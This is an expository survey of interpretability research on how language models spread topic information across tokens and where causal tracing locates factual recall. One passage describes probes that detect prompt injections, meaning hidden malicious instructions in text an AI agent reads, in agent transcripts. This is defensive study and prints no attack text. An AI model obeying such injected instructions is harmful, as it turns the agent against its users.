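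The Temporal SAE loss doesn't reliably produce the smoothness it is designed to produce. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained its own Temporal SAEs and reproduced the smoothness on only one of two models. It scored how sharply features jump between neighbouring tokens, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level group was smoother than the low-level group (0.10 against 0.15), as in the original paper. On Pythia-160M, the high-level group was less smooth (0.18 against 0.11), whereas the original paper had reported that it was smoother (0.09 against 0.17).

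*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports a steering experiment with 30 features. Adding the direction of a high-level feature to the model's states changed the content of the generated text and kept it more coherent than steering with standard SAEs did. The directions can therefore influence the output, but steering doesn't test whether the model relies on them at many positions without intervention.

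### Features with their own timescales

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* begins with standard SAEs, whose training doesn't favour persistence. When a feature is active, the hidden state points further than average in that feature's direction. For each feature, the paper measured what share of this initial rise remained some tokens later. It did this on natural documents and on a control text made of whole sentences from different documents, which breaks the continuity of the document.

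In natural documents, the share fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.32, and in the shuffled text as the distance to a power between −0.87 and −0.92. At those rates, 14% of the signal one token later would remain after 512 tokens of a natural document, compared with less than 1% in the shuffled text. The method can't have created the persistence here. But natural documents also keep using words about their subject, and shuffling removes those words along with the earlier context. So the comparison doesn't show whether the model carries the topic forward or infers it again from new words.

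Features from earlier tokens also helped slightly to reconstruct later states. Adding the previous token's activations removed between 0.4% and 0.9% of the SAE's remaining error, and activations from shuffled text removed none. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues had already found such dependence between whole hidden states. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, as using attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each state and applying sparse features only to the remainder. The predictable part seems a natural place for topic information, but it is hard to interpret because thousands of features contribute to it at once.

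A Persistent SAE instead gives every feature a memory:

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activation at token t, and h(t) is its running value (not a hidden state). The SAE reconstructs the language model's hidden state from these running values. Each feature has its own learned λ, up to a limit of 0.999. If a feature doesn't activate for n tokens, its running value falls to λ^n of what it was, so it halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens. This half-life is about 7 tokens for λ = 0.9 and 69 tokens for λ = 0.99.

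Most features decayed much faster than that. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.14 and the 95th percentile was about 0.45. Even at 0.45, more than half of the value is gone after one token. The paper's slow Gemma features, such as one for cosmology and one for ethnic conflict, have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, or half-lives of about three to eight tokens. With a half-life of eight tokens, less than a thousandth of a value remains after 100 tokens. If such a feature still indicates the topic at that distance, new activations must have renewed it.

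To test what information the slow features contain, the paper joined segments on different MMLU subjects and trained a probe to predict the current subject at every token. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B with a probe given either 1% of the features (164) or all of them. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Features | Order of selection | 1% of features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
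| Standard SAE | Random | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, averaged over time with λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 164 features did as well as all the features of a standard SAE, so λ can be used to find features that carry the subject without needing labels. Applying the same kind of running average to an ordinary SAE (second row) raised its score from 0.79 to 0.91, higher than the Persistent SAE's, although the averaged features reconstructed the hidden states badly. Much of what the probe finds in a slow feature may therefore come from the averaging, which combines evidence from many tokens in one place.

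A closer look at one text points the same way. It consisted of four sentences on biology, physics, business ethics and politics, and the paper compared the slow features at every pair of tokens, after subtracting their average over the text. The running values were similar within a segment and dissimilar across segments, with a gap of 0.57 between the two mean similarities. Before any averaging, the activations a(t) of the same features were almost as similar across segments (0.14 on average) as inside a single one (0.17). (The negative similarities across segments mean little, because subtracting the average gives even four completely unrelated vectors a similarity of −1/3.)

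The paper acknowledges that its slow features are smooth partly by construction. On Gemma, their running values scored 0.03 for jumps between tokens, but their activations scored 0.26, making the activations less smooth than the features of a standard SAE. So this method shows that evidence about the topic is scattered over the tokens of a passage, but not that the model holds the assembled topic at each token.

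The paper's only test of whether the model uses this information involves prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Gemma-2-2B read records of agents at work and had to say whether an injection had occurred. Probes on fast features detected the injection well at the point where it ended but fell towards chance later, while probes on slow features could still partly detect it for up to 350 tokens. Adding a direction built from slow features to the state at the final token shifted Gemma's answer towards "yes" more consistently than adding directions from standard SAEs. The model can therefore use this kind of information, but the test concerned injections rather than topics and changed the state at only one token.

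### Passages instead of tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that adding a memory or a smoothness loss doesn't solve the basic problem, because the SAE still has to reconstruct individual tokens. Their example is a feature that seems to detect a change of plan in a chain of reasoning but responds to the word "wait", even in "Please wait by the entrance". They therefore average the hidden states over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and train the SAE on the averages. In the three versions they train, Mean-Chunk reconstructs a chunk's average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both.

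They trained all three, along with a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE, on layer 21 activations of Qwen3.5-9B from the same billion tokens. A language model then judged 1,000 randomly chosen features of each SAE, using ten texts that strongly activated each feature. It counted a feature as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no fixed phrase or formatting could explain. High-level features made up 34.8% of the sample for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for the standard SAE and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. The Temporal SAE's contrastive loss therefore did not make high-level features more common by this measure.

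Cross-Chunk did best at matching a chunk with another from the same document, choosing among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared almost no words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk's features also persisted the most from one chunk to the next, but its training rewards this, since a feature can help predict the neighbouring chunk only if it concerns something the two chunks share.

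In the retrieval experiment, the language model processed each chunk separately, so attention could not carry information between them. If both chunks reveal the same subject, each must contain enough evidence for it in its own text. The evidence for a topic is therefore redundant at the scale of 32 or more tokens, much as in the example where deleting half the tokens left the topic clear.

An average over a chunk, however, doesn't show which tokens the topic information came from. The average would be much the same whether every token carried a weak trace of the topic or one token in twenty carried a strong one. Mean-Chunk features steered the generated text best, but that doesn't settle the question either, because Wang and colleagues added each direction throughout the prompt and the continuation.

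### Context that gathers at punctuation

Some positions seem to matter more than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compared how often its features were active on each kind of word with how common that kind of word is. The fastest features were disproportionately active on nouns, while the slowest were disproportionately active on punctuation and conjunctions, which carry almost no information about a subject by themselves.

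Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found a similar pattern when they tried to recover the preceding text from a single token. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the text from it. On Wikipedia articles, this worked best from determiners such as "the" and from punctuation, and worst from nouns, in OPT, Phi and Llama models.

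This measures what a strong decoder can recover. The last state of a prompt almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so the differences concern how accessible the earlier text is, not whether it is present. They may arise because the state at a noun also has to represent the noun, which leaves less room for context than at a comma.

To see whether models need these tokens, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the text. Deleting punctuation lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through long irrelevant passages. But deletion also makes a text ungrammatical and harder to understand, and the study doesn't compare it with deleting equally many words of other kinds. The losses also don't closely match the decoding results. Determiners were among the tokens that carried the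 most information about their context, yet deleting all articles barely changed Llama-3-8B's score on BABILong (0.388 before and 0.389 after).

A better test is to change the hidden states and leave the text alone. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At one layer at a time, they zeroed either the states at all periods and question marks or all the other states. The punctuation is necessary if accuracy collapses when its states are zeroed, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when only its states are kept. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of Gemma's.

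In GPT-2's late layers, the question mark alone was sufficient. This is less surprising than it looks, because the question mark is the last token in the example problems, where the model makes its prediction. By then, attention should already have brought over whatever the answer requires. More interestingly, the periods were necessary in the first five layers, and replacing the state at the first period with one from another problem could make GPT-2 answer as if its first sentence had come from that problem. This worked best at layer 4, the point at which exchanging the words of the sentence stopped having much effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the sentence to its period in those layers.

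The same exchange had a negligible effect in Gemma, so not all transformers gather information at periods. The information gathered in GPT-2 was also a statement about a particular person, not a topic. If information from whole sentences gathers at periods, it includes facts as well as topics, which weakens the contrast between them.

### What a paragraph break carries

A blank line between paragraphs is often a single token made of two newline characters. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) found that moving the states at this token into another run transferred a lot of information about the upcoming paragraph.

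In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the next paragraph a model's states contain at a paragraph break. They had Llama-3.2-3B write about a million texts and saved its states at the paragraph breaks. In one method, they inserted the saved states into a prompt that contained only a paragraph break and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to the vector that a separate system, SONAR, uses to encode a paragraph, and had SONAR turn the vector back into text. They compared the results with the paragraph that Llama had originally written. A language model also judged whether the two texts had at least related subjects and whether they shared details and some supporting facts.

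| Source of the text | Mean similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation from the saved states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Llama with the full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

An empty prompt gave a similarity of 0.20 and a related subject in 4% of cases. Revealing the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised the similarity to 0.50, so the paragraph break holds about as much information as a short opening phrase. The linear map usually recovered the subject but rarely the details. In one example, the original paragraph was about migraine triggers. The map produced a vague, repetitive paragraph about managing migraines, while the continuation was about sleep.

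The linear map shows that the coming topic can be decoded from a single position. But the map learned from 100,000 examples, so it may also supply connections that the model doesn't make, as the paper notes. The continuation method needs no training, and it shows that the model can write from these states when it has no other context. In a normal text, the model can attend to the whole earlier passage, so it may not need the paragraph break.

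Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the new topic appears. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on 20 pairs of topics, then applied the continuation method to each of the ten tokens on either side of the break. The continuations' similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In a text that went from blockchain to Mayan architecture, continuations from the tokens before the break had a similarity of between 0.45 and 0.55 to the blockchain paragraph. Ordinary words near the end of a paragraph therefore also hold information about its topic, and the model switches to the next topic at the break.

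The paragraph-break token itself seems to cause some of this. When the researchers inserted a break five tokens too early, the states there already gave a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, though the effect varied a lot from case to case.

Other line breaks have less effect on the text that follows. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested where models store the word that the next line of a poem has to rhyme with. For example, when the first line ended in "fright", the researchers replaced the state at one position with the state from a version that ended in "fear". If the swap worked, the next line rhymed with "fear". In Llama-3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, swapping the state at the newline had no more effect than noise, while swapping it at the rhyme word worked well. Of the Gemma-3 models, only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, showed an effect at the newline, which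 reached 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for topics and rhymes may differ because a model can attend directly to the rhyme word, while no single word contains a paragraph's topic. But the two studies also used different models and measures.

### Readable at many positions, written at a few

These results can all be true together. In the earlier example of ten tokens about sport, suppose attention collects the evidence at the period that follows, so the state there holds the full log-odds of 4.0. The next ten tokens attend to the period and copy the result into their own streams. A probe at any of these ten positions will give sport a probability of 0.982, even at words like "of" and "which". The topic looks evenly spread because the model has written it at one position and copied it to the others.

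Altering one copy would leave the other nine intact, but if the period were altered before the copying, all ten would drop to even odds. The exception is if the later tokens also attend directly to the words about sport, in which case the model can do without the period. Probes and SAE features look the same whether or not the model needs the period, so they can't show whether a topic depends on a few positions.

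Activation patching could test whether topic information is spread over many tokens. Researchers would take two long passages, one on sport and one on politics, and exchange the middle-layer states at the punctuation marks only. They would then repeat this at the same number of ordinary words and compare how far each exchange changes the topic of the continuation. Chauhan and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, but they used logic problems and got a different result in each of their three models. If exchanging the states at punctuation alone changed the topic, then topics would also depend on a few positions in the middle layers, which the hypothesis predicts only for facts.

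## Where in the network are stored facts recalled?

Researchers have run patching experiments on factual recall, but they have not yet run the same kind of experiment on topic information. Most of this work uses causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to find where GPT models recall facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that h(i, 0) becomes h(i, 0) + ε. The noise follows a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which makes the subject hard to recognize. The rest of the prompt still implies a place with a downtown, but "Seattle" becomes a much less likely answer.

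The restored run starts from the same noisy vectors, but at one position and one layer the researchers replace the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the corrupted run lacked. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the study, has 48 layers, so a full trace of the seven-token prompt takes 336 restored runs.

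Let P be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(i, l) its probability after restoring the state at position i and layer l. Then:

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h(i, l) = P*(i, l) − P*

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run, and restoring the state at "le" after layer 15 raises the second probability to 40%. The total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state is 30 points. Some later studies divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which gives 0.6 here. On this scale, 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

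A large indirect effect isn't always informative. Restoring the state at "downtown" after the last layer always recovers the full 50 points, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state.

### An early site at the end of the subject

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct object's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They found large indirect effects at the answer position in the last layers, as expected. They also found large indirect effects at the last subject token in the middle layers, a location they call the early site.

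The effect at the early site was strongest at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring a single state raised the probability by 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at that layer, which implies a smaller effect of about 6.5 points. Either effect is large for one vector, since every other position in the subject's name remains corrupted, and this supports the idea that facts depend on a few positions.

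To find out which part of a layer matters, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, instead of whole hidden states. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, for layers centred on layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention. At the answer position, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32.

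### Severing the MLPs

A restored state at the last subject token could help in two ways. It might already contain the information needed at the answer position, or it might only be an input that later MLPs at the same position use to produce that information. Meng and colleagues designed a further test to distinguish these possibilities.

They first saved the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored the clean state at some layer l, as before, but held all later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values, m*. By a later layer L, the state at that position is therefore:

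h(i, L) = h(i, l) + Σ a(i, k) + Σ m*(i, k), with k running from l + 1 to L

Only the attention terms can respond to the restored state. If the state needs further processing by the MLPs, its effect should disappear.

States in the lowest layers lost their effect in this test, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. When Meng and colleagues froze the attention outputs in the same way, they saw no such difference between low and high layers. So a clean state from a low layer helps only if the MLPs above it can process it, and most of that processing is over by the higher layers.

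From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that models recall facts in the MLPs of a range of middle layers while processing the last subject token. In their account, each of these MLPs takes an input that identifies the subject and adds some of the subject's properties to the residual stream. The properties accumulate from layer to layer, and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well, and they tested this by editing weights.

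The original examples include exceptions to the claim about the last subject token. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". In these cases, an early part of the name may be enough to suggest the answer. For example, "Madame" suggests France whether or not the model has stored any facts about this woman.

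### What the method adds to the result

The results of causal tracing could depend on several choices in its setup. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the type of corruption, the number of layers restored together, and the measure of success.

They corrupted the prompts by replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They traced 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with swapped subjects. Across the window sizes they tried, noise gave peaks two to five times higher.

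Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because it creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. They found some evidence for this in a smaller GPT-2 model on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the missing name, and on clean sentences they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the heads switched to the other name. When they added noise, the heads divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise had disrupted the copying. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that tracing with noise gives false results. On some arithmetic problems, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

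Meng and colleagues had ruled out the possibility that the last subject token stands out only because it is also the last noisy token. When they added noise to the following token as well, the effects shrank somewhat but still peaked at the last subject token.

The number of layers restored at once matters because layers can have a larger effect together than separately. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLPs together with restoring the same MLPs one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively. This may be because restoring a group stops corrupted information from re-entering between layers, or because the layers do something jointly that none of them does alone. A peak reported at layer 17 with a ten-layer window therefore reflects the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

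Probability, the usual measure of success, can also exaggerate differences between positions. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. Suppose the model chooses only between "Seattle" and "Portland", and the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Restoring a state at "Need" in the corrupted run raises the difference by 2, and restoring one at "le" raises it by 4. The second effect is twice as large in logits but about three times as large in probability, because the probability of "Seattle" rises from 0.047 to 0.269 with the first restoration and from 0.047 to 0.731 with the second.

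In GPT-2 XL, the relative importance of the last subject token depended on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens if measured by probability, but only 1.22 times if measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Of the three parts of the hypothesis, the claim about the last subject token seems to depend most on how researchers measure it.

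### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

An average over 1,000 facts is hard to interpret if the model reached its answers in different ways. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorized her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The facts came from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built and used for their traces. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such shortcuts. They also found 365 facts about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized them.

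They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. To count as exact recall, an answer had to be correct, appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt, concern a popular subject, and not match any known shortcut. The shortcut set used invented people, so the model could not have memorized anything about them. Guesses were answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that the model did not give consistently when the prompt was reworded.

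Tracing again pointed to the middle MLPs for exact recall, while late MLPs at the last position of the prompt were critical for shortcuts and guesses. The early site therefore appears in the cases where the model is most likely to be recalling a memorized fact, which supports the hypothesis better than the original average did. However, the exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 distinct facts, and Saynova and colleagues had to use views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate what the model had memorized.

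The layer with the largest effect also seems to vary from fact to fact, which averaging hides. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, higher than at any fixed layer. Picking the maximum each time inflates this figure somewhat.

### One fact in several wordings

The traced layer can vary even for a single fact. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring knowledge in language models and uses it to trace reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL.

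| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |

Benz and colleagues published these few hand-picked cases in July 2026 as a starting point for further work. The layers that tracing identifies vary from case to case, but all fall between 12 and 20 out of 48.

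Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL attends only to earlier tokens, so the clean states at "Tower" are identical in both prompts at every layer. Yet the traced layer is 16 for one prompt and 20 for the other. If both traces peaked at the last subject token, as they usually do, the model can't have recalled the fact there at two different depths. The difference must then come from the random noise or from the later words, which affect when and how other positions use the state at "Tower". The traced layer therefore partly reflects what happens after recall.

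Benz and colleagues also converted intermediate states into word predictions. In the two Space Needle prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was among the ten most likely words at layer 2 or 3, long before the traced layer. This early prediction disappeared when "downtown" came earlier in the sentence. They suggest that the model directly associates "downtown" with "Seattle". If so, the model can draw on both a general association and a specific fact when completing a single prompt.

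The same problem is more extreme for rules. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each in three forms. For the geometric mean, the formula is √(a × b), the description is the square root of the product, and an instance is that the geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6. The effects were strongest at the last subject token in all three forms, but the depth varied between forms.

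| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | layers 2–4 | layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | layers 3–5 | layers 12–14 |
| Llama-3-8B | layers 7–9 | layers 15–16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not keep a rule in one place. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the peak for an instance comes about 11 layers after the peak for the formula, a large gap to attribute to wording. But an instance also requires arithmetic, so its later peak may show where the model prepares for a calculation, and the rule itself may come from the same early layers as the formula. The researchers reached 1,000 prompts per form by repeating a smaller set, so the averages rest on fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

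### Other transformers

Meng and colleagues found the early site in several other GPT-style models, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In those two, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a larger effect than in GPT-2 XL. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same site, with a weaker peak, in masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words in any order.

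The roles of MLPs and attention are less consistent across models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. Restoring MLP outputs in the early layers had the largest effect in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. The researchers then severed the layer where each module's effects were most concentrated and measured how much this reduced the average indirect effect.

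| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, attention mattered least in the models where restoring it had seemed most important. Choe and colleagues argue that severing one attention layer is too weak an intervention, because information can take another route. They zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top predictions were still plausible words for the subject. This time, zeroing early attention substantially reduced that number in the Qwen models, and they conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention.

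A simpler explanation is that the early attention layers combine the tokens of the name. An MLP at "le" can't retrieve facts about the Space Needle until attention has brought in "Space" and "Need", so blocking this step would damage recall wherever the facts are stored. Meng and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the early attention effects in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL to gather the name in. The large losses from severing MLPs in every model also fit this explanation. The contrast doesn't follow model families neatly either, since blocking early attention had a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B too.

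Mixture-of-experts models make it possible to test whether recall can be traced to part of a layer. They replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored the output of a whole expert layer and then the contributions of single experts. In Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's effect on average, and restoring it worked better than restoring other active experts. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, restoring the selected expert worked less well than restoring the alternative, but restoring the selected pair worked better than restoring other pairs. Restoring a layer can therefore recover a fact even when no single expert is responsible. Lu and colleagues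 intervened only at the answer position, so their results concern a later stage than the early site.

### Instruction-tuned models

Most people use models trained further to follow instructions. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced three models before and after this training, using noise and 100 CounterFact prompts. The table shows the layer with the largest effect at the last subject token, with that effect as a share of the total in brackets.

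| Model | Number of layers | Peak before | Peak after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 11 (0.34) | 12 (0.31) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 (0.28) | 4 (0.34) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 (0.83) | 14 (1.11) |

Instruction tuning hardly moved the peak in OLMo and Llama. It moved the peak by six layers in Qwen3, but the base model already had a broad plateau, with an effect of 0.70 at layer 14. The two Qwen3 figures also come from only 48 and 41 prompts, because Kwon and colleagues excluded prompts where noise made too little difference. (A share above 1 means that the correct answer became more likely than in the clean run.) The differences between model families are larger than the changes from tuning. Llama's peak, at layer 4, is only an eighth of the way through the network, so "middle layers" describes GPT-2 XL better than transformers in general.

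In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They then copied hidden states one at a time from the true statement into the false one. States at the subject, the object and the last token had the most influence on the answer. Maps of this influence for the original and instruction-tuned models had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven datasets.

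Those correlations make the models look slightly more alike than they are, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Even so, single cells differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statements also contain the object, so the model has to check a fact rather than produce it. In a more direct experiment, the researchers inserted states from one model into the other. States from the original model almost always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse often failed. Instruction tuning seems to preserve the original way of representing facts while adding new ways.

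### Mamba, a model without attention or MLPs

If the early site depended on the design of transformers, it should be missing from a model built differently. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested this on Mamba-2.8b. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of looking back at earlier tokens with attention. It has one kind of block in place of attention and MLPs:

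h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + o(i, l), where o(i, l) = W_o (s(i, l) ⊗ g(i, l))

The vector s brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does. The vector g is a gate computed from the current position alone. The block multiplies s and g entry by entry (⊗) and passes the result through the matrix W_o.

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts and followed Zhang and Nanda's advice to swap subjects instead of adding noise. For example, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. Restoring hidden states identified the same two sites as in GPT models: the last subject token in the early to middle layers and the last prompt token in later layers. The early site can therefore appear without added noise and in a model that is not a transformer.

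Mamba's components did not divide between the early and late sites as a transformer's do. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, MLP outputs had an effect only at the early site. In Mamba, s had strong effects only at the late site, as attention does in transformers, but no component had strong effects only at the early site. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

The researchers then repeated the severing test by holding s, g or o at the last subject token to their corrupted values. Each greatly reduced the effect of restoring states before about layer 27. Holding o reduced it most, followed by g and then s. Holding o also cuts off the contributions of s and g, and because the Mamba block multiplies s by g, corrupting either one corrupts the product. The severing test therefore cannot localize recall to one part of a Mamba block as clearly as it does to the MLPs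 in GPT-2 XL. However, the division between layers was sharper than in the transformer. Restoring states at the last subject token had strong effects up to layer 46 and almost none in later layers, where the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to its maximum.

In Mamba, the hypothesis holds for the position, roughly holds for the range of layers, and does not hold for the module.

### A step in recall

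Tracing changes hidden states, not the weights where facts are stored. The state at "le" after layer 15 contains what every layer up to that point has written there, so a large effect at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15's weights hold the fact. The severing test narrows the search to a range of MLPs at one position, but it doesn't show what those MLPs contribute.

The MLPs at "le" may add the city, as Meng and colleagues propose, or they may only combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of a particular tower, leaving other weights to supply the city later, at another position. Adding noise to the subject's tokens and then restoring activations doesn't separate these accounts, because the noise hides both which building the prompt is about and where it is, and restoring either piece of information would make "Seattle" more likely. Both accounts also predict an early site at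 the last subject token, and both predict that severing the MLPs will remove the effect of the lowest layers. Swapping the subject instead of adding noise doesn't separate them either, because the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower differ in both identity and city. Separating them would require evidence of whether the city is already present at "le" when attention reads from that position.

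## How does attention carry a fact to the answer?

Mor Geva and colleagues studied what attention carries from the subject to the answer position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). They gave each model about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly.

### Blocking a path

An attention head computes a score for every position it can attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. To block attention to a position, researchers set its score to −∞. Since exp(−∞) is 0, that position gets no weight, and the other weights scale up so that they still add up to 1. Suppose a head at "downtown" gives 0.5 of its attention to "le", 0.3 to "in" and 0.2 to "downtown" itself. With "le" blocked, the weights become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

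Attention blocking leaves the prompt intact, unlike causal tracing. Blocking attention in only one layer might let information cross in a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention from the answer position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other earlier tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, in lower layers. The relation's effect came in lower layers whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first. So the answer position seems to receive the relation before it receives the decisive information about the subject.

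The method can miss indirect routes. If "in" has already received information about the Space Needle from "le", "downtown" can still get it from "in" after the direct path is blocked. A large drop therefore shows that a path matters, but the information may still have travelled even when the drop is small.

### What attention finds at the subject

To see what is available at the last subject token, Geva and colleagues converted its hidden state into word predictions, using the map that the model normally applies to its final state. For "Iron Man", the top predictions at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They measured this with the attributes rate:

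attributes rate = (number of the top 50 tokens that belong to A) / 50

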